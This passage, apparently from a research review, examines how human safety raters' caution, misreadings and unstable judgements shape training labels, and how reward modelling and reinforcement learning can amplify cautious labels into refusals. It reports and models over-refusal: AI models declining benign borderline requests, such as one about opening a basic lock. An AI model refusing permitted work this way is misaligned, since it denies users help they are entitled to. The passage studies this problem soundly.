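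The South Asian gap is large, but its cause is unclear. The model had no term for country, and many raters were in India, so a difference between the Indian and US rater pools could appear as a difference between ethnic groups. A more detailed version of the model makes this less likely, because the gap among men was 0.24 in the first round, which had raters in both countries, and 1.44 in the third, which had raters only in the US. But the third round was DICES-350, which kept just 21 Asian raters of any background. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether people in India and the US have different thresholds.

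The more detailed model tested whether combinations of traits had effects beyond those of each trait separately. East Asian women flagged less than their race and gender would separately suggest, and South Asian women probably flagged more. Homan and colleagues call these effects strong, and the interval for East Asian women excludes zero. But the model included dozens of combinations, so a few should look convincing by chance, and the researchers acknowledge that it predicted only roughly as well as the simpler model.

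Younger raters flagged more than older ones, according to the paper's coefficients and discussion, although one sentence in the paper reverses the two groups. The age gap was smaller among East Asian raters than among White raters.

The simpler model's coefficients suggest that race, gender, age and education together account for roughly 30% of the variance in caution between raters. About half of that comes from the South Asian gap. The estimate describes the raters the model was fitted to, so predictions for new raters would be worse.

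### Traits and harm ratings in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* has fewer raters than DICES but much more information about each. Li and colleagues started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from fully benign (level 0) to unmistakably harmful (level 1). An algorithm then selected 150 prompts, 64% of them from levels 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The 100 raters, who all lived in the US, scored every prompt from 0 to 100 in random order, imagining that an AI assistant would give a helpful and accurate response. The researchers defined 0 with a question about the weather in Seattle and 100 with a question about trafficking children, and let raters decide where to place everything in between.

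Raters disagreed most on prompts from level 0.4 to level 0.8. The levels are only a rough guide to how harmful people found a prompt, since their correlation with the human ratings was 0.59.

The researchers recorded ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures, including moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI, and condensed the psychological measures into three factors. Traits alone explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, and adding combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27%.

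The 2.3% figure understates how well traits explain differences between raters. It is a share of all the variation in ratings, most of which comes from the prompts, as Li and colleagues point out. A rater's education is the same for every prompt, so on its own it can explain only why some raters give higher scores on average. Traits would explain 23% of the differences between raters' averages if those differences made up 10% of the total variance, and about 8% if they made up 30%.

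The small number of raters has the opposite effect, making traits appear to explain more than they do. Among 100 raters, ten traits unrelated to caution would on average explain about 10% of the differences in average rating by chance. The model with combinations had 24 predictors, which would explain about 24% by chance, and probably more because they were selected from a larger set. Some of the rise from 2.3% to 6.9% is therefore probably noise.

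Homan and colleagues' demographic model explained 28% of the variance in DICES, but this figure isn't comparable to the earlier percentage because the model also included the round of data collection. Round had some of the largest effects, and the third round had more conversations that experts considered unsafe.

In *PluriHarms*, people gave higher harm ratings if they had more experience of toxic behaviour online or used social media more often. They gave lower ratings if they were more educated, male or politically liberal. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not have significant effects by themselves.

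All of these directions are tentative because Li and colleagues' trait model had a separate baseline for each prompt but not for each rater. It therefore treated one person's 150 ratings as independent, which makes the p-values too small.

A better test is whether the same traits matter in other datasets. In DICES, less educated raters and women again flagged slightly more, but both intervals include zero. Exposure to toxicity predicts ratings less consistently. Homan and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kumar and colleagues, in which 17,280 people rated social media posts. People who often saw others targeted by toxic content were *less* likely to call a post toxic. Seeing abuse may make people less sensitive to it while suffering it makes them more alert, or the difference may come from the material. Either way, a developer couldn't safely assume that raters with more exposure are more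 cautious.

Li and colleagues also tested whether traits change people's reactions to particular kinds of harm, and found several statistically significant but tiny effects. In one of the largest, White raters reacted more strongly than others to prompts involving harm to children. The coefficient was 0.034, so when both the trait and the feature were one standard deviation above average, the rating rose by an extra 3% or so of a standard deviation.

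### Different uses of the same scale

Raters can agree about which items are worse and still give very different scores. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, four raters scored how harmful the prompts were. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. A developer that treated every score of 3 or more as unsafe would get very different labels depending on the rater. Averaging partly explains the raters' agreement about categories, since their average kappa on safe/unsafe labels for individual responses was only 0.31.

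*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) develops two measures of how well a group's scores track severity. Both require reference labels that classify items as violating or benign, which can come from trained experts or from the rest of the crowd.

The first measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that a random violating item gets a higher score than a random benign one. To calculate it, one takes each score s on the scale, multiplies two proportions, and adds up the results:

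P(benign item scores below s) × P(violating item scores exactly s).

The second, monotonic precision area, measures whether items are more likely to be violations with each step up the scale. It is high if the share of violations among items at each score climbs steadily from the bottom of the scale to the top, and lower if that share stalls or drops along the way. Suppose that violations make up 10% of the items a rater scores 0, 40% of those scored 1, 2 or 3, and 80% of those scored 4. This rater can tell violating items from benign ones fairly well, but an item they score 3 is no more likely to be a violation than one they score 1.

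Mishra and colleagues found this pattern in DIVE, a dataset from *Whose View of Safety?* in which people of different ethnicities, ages and genders scored AI-generated images from 0 to 4. With experts as the reference, Latine and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision, although they separated violating from benign images about as well as other groups. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of images that were violations didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3.

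Black groups scored lowest on both measures when the crowd was the reference, but not when the experts were. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd misses, in which case the low scores reflect a fault in the crowd reference.

Mishra and colleagues also applied the measures to the 107,620 comments in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. Kumar and colleagues had found that religious people, even the mildly religious, tended to give higher toxicity scores. Mishra and colleagues found that high scores from groups who considered religion important were less reliable signs of what other raters considered severe. *PluriHarms* found no significant effect of religion on its own, so religion is another trait whose effect seems to depend on the task.

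Neither measure captures caution, because a group could raise all its scores by one point, without exceeding the top of the scale, and get the same results. The measures also can't show whether two groups perceive different amounts of harm or perceive the same harm and score it differently. Mishra and colleagues warn that raters' habits in using a scale could lead models to refuse benign requests, but they didn't train a model to test this.

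### Attitudes to risk

No published study appears to have measured raters' attitudes to risk and compared them with their safety labels. *PluriHarms* came close, with 60 questions on values, empathy, imagination and AI literacy, but it had no scale for risk.

The closest evidence concerns attitudes toward AI rather than risk tolerance. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI system, and those who liked AI more left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude survey, so the result covers a self-selected minority. It still suggests that attitudes can affect labels even when, as here, the task has objectively correct answers. The researchers note that such characteristics are rarely measured.

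A direct study wouldn't have to be large. Raters could label a shared set of borderline prompts, then rate how bad each type of mistake is and estimate how many people who ask such questions mean harm. About 85 raters would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between one of these answers and caution. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 195.

### Group membership and individual caution

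Demographic group predicts a rater's caution poorly. In DICES, the caution of raters who share the same race, gender, age and education still varies with a standard deviation of 0.90. Under the same model, 50 labels from one rater would estimate that person's caution with a standard error of about 0.2, provided that other raters had already established how harmful the conversations were. Fifty labels are inexpensive to collect and don't require asking raters about their race.

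Similarly, in *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues predicted people's ratings better from their own earlier ratings than from the group's average. But a person's earlier ratings are still a limited guide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters in this dataset varied in consistency, with no clear line between good and bad raters.

*Whose View of Safety?* is more favourable to demographics, calling them a "crucial proxy" for differing viewpoints. It argues that differences between groups depend on context, and that an average over many items can hide a large gap on a few of them.

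Black and White raters in DICES-350 had almost the same average caution over the whole dataset, but they differed widely on one conversation. In it, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. At these rates, a majority vote of five White raters would label the conversation unsafe about 25% of the time, and a majority vote of five Black raters about 84% of the time.

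The history of lynching makes luck an unlikely explanation for this gap, although Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration, and luck alone would produce a gap this large between two such groups in about four of 350 conversations. Other results fit the same pattern. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of flagging a conversation rose from 20% for benign content to 53% for extreme content, while White raters' rose by only 11 percentage points. Again, there were only ten Indigenous raters. Each of the four raters in *DisaBench* gave the highest harm scores to categories that matched their own experience of disability.

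A rater's group can therefore matter a lot for particular harms, even where groups hardly differ on average. This is a good reason to recruit widely, because a panel without Black raters would probably have rated the lynching conversation as safe. But it does little to justify adjusting a rater's labels according to their group. Someone who recognises a reference to lynching may be relaxed about lock-picking, and only that person's labels on both subjects would show it.

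## Separating caution from misread instructions, vague rules and unstable judgement

A rater who flags more items than other raters may have a low threshold for calling something unsafe, but may also have misread the task, interpreted a vague rule strictly, or had no settled view, in which case the labels could differ on another day. If a user tells a chatbot a racist joke and the chatbot changes the subject, four raters could label the reply unsafe, each for a different one of these reasons.

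| Reason for the flag | What would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misread task: the rater judged the joke, not the reply | The rater flags even firm refusals if the user's message was harmful | Clarify the instructions and relabel |
| Vague rule: the policy doesn't cover changing the subject | Raters split on replies of this kind but agree on others | Settle the question and add the answer to the policy |
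| Unstable judgement: the rater has no firm view | The rater labels the same reply differently next week | Improve the question, or give the label less weight |
| Caution: the rater thinks a mild reply encourages racism | The rater flags many kinds of borderline reply, and does so again next week | Correct the label if raters are applying a policy; keep it if they are reporting their views |

These problems need different remedies, because more training can't teach raters an answer that the policy doesn't contain, and a better policy doesn't help a rater who is judging the wrong message. It can also be hard to tell a vague rule from a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that asks for "a sense of brotherhood". Clarifying it means choosing whose idea of brotherhood to use.

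The estimates of caution described earlier can't separate caution from misread instructions, vague rules or unstable judgement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation among raters, which a statistical model can learn, from random variation. Misreadings and strict readings of a vague rule are both systematic, so a severity model will count them as caution.

A rater who misreads the instructions can produce the same figures as Ana, the invented cautious rater who flagged 90% of violating items and 30% of benign ones. Suppose the user says something harmful in 40 of 100 conversations, and the chatbot's reply is unsafe in 20 of those 40 and in none of the others. A rater who judges the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply flags 90% of the 40 conversations and 10% of the other 60. The rater has then flagged 18 of the 20 unsafe replies and 24 of the 80 safe ones,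 or 90% and 30%. The rater's c is −0.38, the same as Ana's, but one sentence of instruction might bring it to zero.

### Learning a rater's rules from labels

Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they decided. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the labels and call the result an Annotator Policy Model.

To build a list of concepts that a text might mention, they first had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails. They then removed near-duplicates and merged related terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. To label a text, they use an embedding model (which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning) to measure how similar the text is to each concept. A further step sets most of the 483 values to 0 and the rest to 1, leaving about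 ten active concepts per text. The concepts are meant to record only facts about the text, such as that it mentions weapons. Each rater's model then shows whether that rater objects.

The researchers then fit one of two simple models to each rater's labels. The first is a logistic regression:

log-odds(unsafe) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈₃x₄₈₃

Each x is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and no weight w can be negative. When GPT-4o itself was the rater, the weights were 1.33 for weaponry and 0.27 for instruction. Having both concepts therefore multiplied a text's odds of an unsafe label by about five.

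The second model is a list of rules, and it labels a text unsafe if any one of them applies. The rules for GPT-4o included "weaponry", "evasion techniques", and the combination of "substances" and "drug consumption methods".

Both models treat a text as safe unless something in it counts as evidence of harm. Oesterling and colleagues argue that people call a text unsafe because of what it contains, and never call one safe because it discusses a topic such as restaurants. Counting only what a text contains as evidence of harm prevents absurd rules such as "unsafe if it does not mention food".

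### How well the models fit

Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five AI models acting as raters. The regression predicted 73% to 82% of their labels on the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, and 74% to 79% on WildGuardMix. It reached the "over 80%" given in the paper's abstract for only three of the five models on BeaverTails and for none on WildGuardMix. It predicted 90% of BeaverTails' own human labels.

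Accuracy can be high when most texts are safe, even if a rule list misses many of the unsafe labels, which matter most in a study of caution. For one of the AI raters on WildGuardMix, the rule list was 79% accurate but caught only 48% of the texts the rater called unsafe. Across the five AI raters, the rule lists caught 47% to 78% of unsafe labels on BeaverTails and 48% to 62% on WildGuardMix.

A second test used raters with known differences. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run ("Alice") and drugs as safe in another ("Bob"). The concepts that appeared only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's all concerned weapons. The method can therefore detect a large, clear difference, though differences between human raters are rarely so clear.

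The third test checked whether the concepts drive the labels. GPT-4o made small edits to texts a rater had flagged, removing the concepts that, according to the rater's model, had led to the flag. The rater then labelled the edited versions. The raters' labels matched the models' predictions on most edited texts. Some edits were sensible, such as replacing a bomb with a gift in advice on shipping a package, but others only added a note that the text was fictional. The test supports the choice of concepts but provides less evidence about individual raters, since almost anyone would change their label after an edit like the one that removed the bomb.

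### What a default to "safe" can hide

Defaulting to "safe" makes the models easy to read but worse at capturing some kinds of caution. A rater may flag anything that isn't clearly harmless, including texts that are merely unfamiliar. No concept on the list explains those flags, so they count as prediction errors. This could account for some of the missed unsafe labels, although a poor choice of concepts would also produce them.

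The models also can't represent reassurance. Many people would object to a request for lock-picking instructions unless the user said the lock was their own. Mentioning ownership can't lower the score, because weights can't be negative. Researchers can work around this by adding the opposite concept, as Oesterling and colleagues do with "model complies" and "model refuses". But this works only for reassurances researchers think of in advance.

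The Annotator Policy Model also loses information about degree. A question about how locks work and a request to pick one silently at night might activate the same concepts. The researchers compare two raters by listing the concepts or rules that only one of them uses. If one rater flags faint hints of burglary and the other flags only flagrant ones, this comparison could miss the difference in threshold that a severity model measures. The two methods therefore work best together, because the severity model shows how much a rater flags and the Annotator Policy Model helps explain which content is responsible.

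### What the models found in DICES

For the human ratings in DICES-350, Oesterling and colleagues built a separate list of concepts, which also described behaviour, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They fitted a rule list to each rater and another to the experts' labels, then looked for rules that only the rater had. They describe three patterns:

- Some raters flagged conversations in which the user was harmful and the chatbot's reply was safe. The instructions asked only about the reply, so the researchers treat this as a misreading.
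- Some flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The experts considered these safe, but the policy didn't say whether changing the subject was enough.
- Some flagged replies that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which the policy didn't cover either.

These results show that a high unsafe rate in DICES does not always come from caution. The researchers give examples of each pattern but don't count the raters who fit it, so we don't know how often a high rate has another cause. Each rater gave only 350 labels, so a rule that covers a handful of conversations could be a coincidence. Researchers could test for this by finding rules in half of a rater's labels and checking whether they hold in the other half.

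A real pattern in a rater's flags can still have more than one explanation. Someone who flags polite replies to racists may have misread the task, or may have understood it and believe that politeness is a kind of approval. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models identify what raters disagree about but not why. Asking a few raters about a few flagged conversations would be an easy way to find out.

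The researchers also compared demographic groups. Unlike the model for older raters, the model for Millennials had a rule about kind replies that change the subject after a false claim. The rule applied to a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth was flat. The researchers suggest adding such rules to the majority's model, so that it covers anything a group considers harmful. Because rules can only add flags, the combined policy would be at least as cautious as the majority's on every item, and usually more so. It could not reflect cases where a group is more tolerant than the majority.

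### How much disagreement comes from the task

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagree about which of two responses is better in two datasets of mostly ordinary chatbot requests. After leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by hand into ten causes. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

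| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
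| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

About a fifth of disagreements involved an unclear user request. For example, given "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the software and the other acted as the server. This figure doesn't show how many disagreements come from ambiguity in the raters' own instructions. Measuring that would require giving raters different instructions for the same items.

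Caution seems to explain few disagreements in these datasets, since only 4% or 5% of the disagreements involved a choice between complying and refusing. Disagreements about which of two refusals was better were four times as common in MultiPref, and many of those were probably about tone. These shares depend on the prompts, though, and a dataset of dangerous requests would presumably have far more disagreements about whether to comply. Sorting the disagreements also took some judgement, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted independently (kappa of about 0.6).

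The format of the question also matters. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each student scored responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same responses in pairs. The choice implied by a student's scores matched the student's direct choice only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either response.

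The students also strongly disagreed about largely different items in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets of items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps twice what chance would give. The experiment didn't repeat either format, so some of the mismatch could come from students changing their minds. The instructions were also deliberately vague.

### Answers that change

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers can look almost random when they are asked again months later. Other people care about the question but form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

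Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in existing data. They counted two scores from one rater as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, they report that 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) were inconsistent. Another of their tables, with the same cut-off for similarity, gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%), and they don't reconcile the two figures. For the median rater, the share of inconsistent pairs was 56%.

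Many of these pairs weren't true repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, and raters can reasonably score different responses differently. In 44 of those 65, the responses also came from the same model. The paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so we can't calculate a rate of inconsistency from these cases.

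In the 44 cases, the scores differed by 35 points on average, and one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the cases showed no real preference, 14 showed a preference formed on the spot, four showed confusion about the task, and one showed a real but unsettled view. But 18 of the 44 concerned greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and only four concerned moral or political questions. People who score replies to greetings carelessly may still have firm views on weapons.

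*PluriHarms*, in which 100 people scored the harm of prompts, is closer to safety labelling. It has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar ones. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (36%), and the median rater was inconsistent on 37% of pairs. These figures also overstate the problem, because in four of the seven pairs the researchers themselves thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. On those four, 8% of ratings differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction, although a single researcher decided which direction was right.

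The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers considered the two prompts equivalent.

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

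Across all three pairs of prompts, 71% of ratings stayed within 15 points and 17% moved by more than 30. One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, but the average scores for these prompts differed by 15 points, so raters may have seen a real difference in what the prompts asked for. The app prompts are the best evidence of unstable judgement, because their averages were almost the same and yet roughly one rater in five moved by more than 30 points. They are also the borderline kind of prompt that is most useful for estimating caution.

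### Whether cautious raters are more consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that more consistent raters gave higher harm scores. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, and the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers conclude that unstable judgements make pooled labels too permissive.

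This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers had AI models sort the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of equally many scores drawn at random from that rater.

Prompts within a theme vary in severity, so the ratio can penalise raters who distinguish degrees of harm. A rater who gives every privacy prompt a 90 gets a low ratio and looks consistent, while one who scores mild privacy prompts differently from serious ones gets a higher ratio.

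The inconsistency ratio could also make cautious raters look consistent because their scores are near the top of the scale and have little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's own variance only partly corrects for this. Suppose that five weapons prompts deserve scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five harmless prompts, which belong to no theme, deserve 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A tolerant rater gives exactly these scores. A cautious rater adds 40 to each but can't go above 100, so the weapons prompts get 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The inconsistency ratio is 0.27 for the tolerant rater and 0.04 for the cautious one, although neither made any random errors and they agree about which prompts are worse, except where the cautious rater's scores were capped at 100.

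The real data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Large differences were rare for the Goldman Sachs prompts, which scored near the bottom of the scale, and common for the app prompts, which scored in the middle. But the Goldman Sachs prompts were also easier to judge, and none of the three equivalent pairs scored close enough to the top to test the ceiling directly. A better test would have raters score the same borderline prompts twice, a week apart. If cautious raters still changed less than tolerant ones whose first scores were equally far from the ends of the scale, the ceiling couldn't be the reason.

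The same problem affects the paper's best-known result, that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, so it overstates the effect of filtering. Likewise, the 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half as much.

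More importantly, choosing raters by this ratio means choosing cautious ones. Labels would change even if the remaining raters were no more reliable than those removed. A developer could therefore make its data stricter while believing it had only removed noise.

Exact repeats avoid the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters, since the measured consistency of a rater who is consistent 85% of the time would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

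### Thresholds that drift

A rater's threshold can also move steadily in one direction. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people widen a category as examples of it become rare. In the experiment closest to safety labelling, participants acted as members of an ethics board and accepted or rejected 240 research proposals. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones less common for some participants. By the end, these participants were rejecting ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while those who saw a steady mix didn't change.

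In experiments with dots that ranged from purple to blue, people began to call purple dots blue as blue ones became rare, even when the researchers warned them about the change or told or paid them to be consistent. The researchers didn't try these measures with the ethics proposals, so raters with a written policy might resist the effect better. A later study of judgements about mental illness, *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, found the same widening, but the effects were small.

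In other settings, rare targets have the opposite effect. People who screen baggage or X-rays tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to whether people are told if they were right. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, but fewer with feedback after every dot. Participants' ability to tell the colours apart, measured by d′, hardly changed, so the shift was in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

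Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. Experience may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices flagged fractures more readily when fractures were rare, and experts flagged them more readily when fractures were common, though the evidence for this contrast was weak (p = 0.04).

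None of these experiments used AI safety labels, but the conditions are similar. As a model improves, its raters see fewer harmful responses, and many never learn whether their labels were right. If they behave like Levari's participants, they will start to flag milder responses. The share of responses labelled unsafe would then fall more slowly than the model's behaviour improves, and the newest training data would be the most cautious. Averaging over raters wouldn't help, because they would all drift the same way.

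A developer could detect drift in a rater's threshold by giving the rater the same borderline items at the start and end of a project. Suppose the rater changes 12 of 40 labels. If six go from safe to unsafe and six go from unsafe to safe, the rater's judgement is unstable but the threshold hasn't moved. If 11 of the 12 go from safe to unsafe, the rater has become more cautious, since chance would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. The repeated items should be a small part of the work, because adding many harmful ones would make harm less rare and weaken the drift being measured.

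## How cautious labels turn into refusals

A minority of cautious raters can be enough to make a model refuse. Suppose that a developer shows a large panel a borderline request, such as the one about opening a basic lock, with a choice between a full answer and a polite refusal. Sixty percent of the raters lean towards the answer but aren't sure, so they pick it 60% of the time. The other 40% are cautious and pick the refusal 95% of the time. The answer then wins this share of the comparisons:

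0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38

Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the gap between the two responses' scores. If p is the share of comparisons that the answer wins, then

r(answer) − r(refusal) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.38 / 0.62) = −0.49.

The refusal gets the higher score even though most raters lean toward the answer. With these probabilities, this happens whenever cautious raters make up more than about 18% of the panel. They have this much influence because they pick the refusal almost every time, while the relaxed raters pick the answer less consistently. If the relaxed raters picked the answer 95% of the time, cautious raters would have to be a majority for the refusal to score higher.

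Taking a majority vote before training makes the problem worse. If five random members of this panel judge each comparison, the majority picks the refusal in 72% of comparisons, and the gap grows to −0.93.

### How optimisation magnifies a small gap

A gap of −0.49 is modest, and a model that simply imitated the panel would still answer 38% of the time. But reinforcement learning doesn't imitate the panel. It searches for responses with high scores, and the main restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved. The model that does best under this objective has

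new odds of answering = old odds of answering × e^(gap/β).

If β is 0.1 and the model starts with even odds of answering, those odds fall to e^−4.9, a probability of about 0.7%. The table shows how the result depends on β and the starting model.

| Chance of answering before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 85% | 77% | 6% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 43% |

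This simplified calculation assumes that the model has only two possible responses, that the developer has enough labels to estimate the gap exactly, and that training continues until no further improvement is possible. Real training runs usually stop earlier. The value of β means little by itself, since multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

The biggest simplification in the calculation is treating the reward model as if it learned a separate gap for every request. A reward model generalises, so cautious labels on lock questions may lower the score of an answer about safes, and many relaxed labels on similar questions may outweigh a few cautious ones. The calculation therefore can't predict a real model's refusal rate, but it does show that a small difference in average preference can become a large difference in behaviour.

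### Preference learning as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the general version of this problem. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. The identity of the rater is one example. They prove that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count:

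BC(a) = average, over all responses b, of the probability that raters prefer a to b.

The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores.

A refusal's score therefore depends on which other responses raters compared it with. Suppose a question about locks has four candidate responses: a full answer, a polite refusal, a curt refusal and a lecture. Sixty percent of raters rank them in that order. The other 40%, who are more cautious, put the polite refusal first, the curt refusal above the lecture, and the full answer either second or last.

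| Where cautious raters put the full answer | Full answer's average win rate | Polite refusal's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 87% | 80% |
| Last | 60% | 80% |

In both cases, 60% of raters prefer the full answer to the polite refusal, so the answer would win if raters compared only those two. But if the cautious raters rank the answer last, the polite refusal gets the higher score because everyone prefers it to the curt refusal and the lecture. Those comparisons have nothing to do with whether the model should answer.

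The example also shows that cautious raters who really rank the answer second can get a refusal by pretending to rank it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts are known to reward this kind of misreporting. Few raters probably misreport strategically, but a rater who sincerely considers any answer worse than a lecture has the same effect.

Instead of counting wins, one could average how good each rater thinks a response is. The two methods rank responses the same way if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Caution doesn't meet this condition, because it lowers the value of risky answers but not of refusals.

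Where the methods differ, preference learning tends to underweight extreme opinions. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to omit them, even though a minority of users badly needs the information.

In safety data, ignoring how strongly raters feel can work for or against caution. A rater who believes an answer might get someone killed has no more influence than one who finds it slightly improper, if both always pick the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no learning method can always recover the average strength of opinion from comparisons alone, so a developer has to ask raters how strongly they feel.

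### Reward models trained on different labels

The same researchers tested these ideas on a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had followed instructions to choose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The split comes from the instructions rather than from differences between raters, but it resembles an extreme difference in how much weight raters give to harm.

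The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one. They also checked how often each model agreed with human raters about which of two responses to an ordinary request was more helpful. Random guessing would agree with the raters 50% of the time.

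| Labels used in training | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained only on harmlessness was excellent at avoiding harm but useless at recognising helpful responses, so a chatbot trained with it would get no particular reward for answering. The combined model scored in between on both measures, as expected if training pools two standards into one.

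The researchers propose *distributional* preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that raters prefer A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a proportion. A large σ means that people score the response very differently, or that they apply different standards. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

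This method can detect mixed standards even if nobody recorded who gave each label. In the bell-curve version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with the two combined. A developer without rater codes could treat such a drop as a warning, but could not tell from it whether the cause was caution or a misunderstanding of the instructions.

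Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried judging each response by the bottom of its range of scores, which penalises responses that some raters would score very badly. In the version with evenly spaced scores, the harmful response then scored higher on 13.4% of jailbreaks, down from 32.1%, and accuracy about helpfulness did not fall.

The same technique could make over-refusal worse. A full answer to a borderline question divides cautious and relaxed raters, so the bottom of its score range would mostly reflect the cautious ones. The researchers didn't test borderline but harmless requests, and they compared only the scores that reward models assign, without training chatbots on them.

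### What developers first blamed

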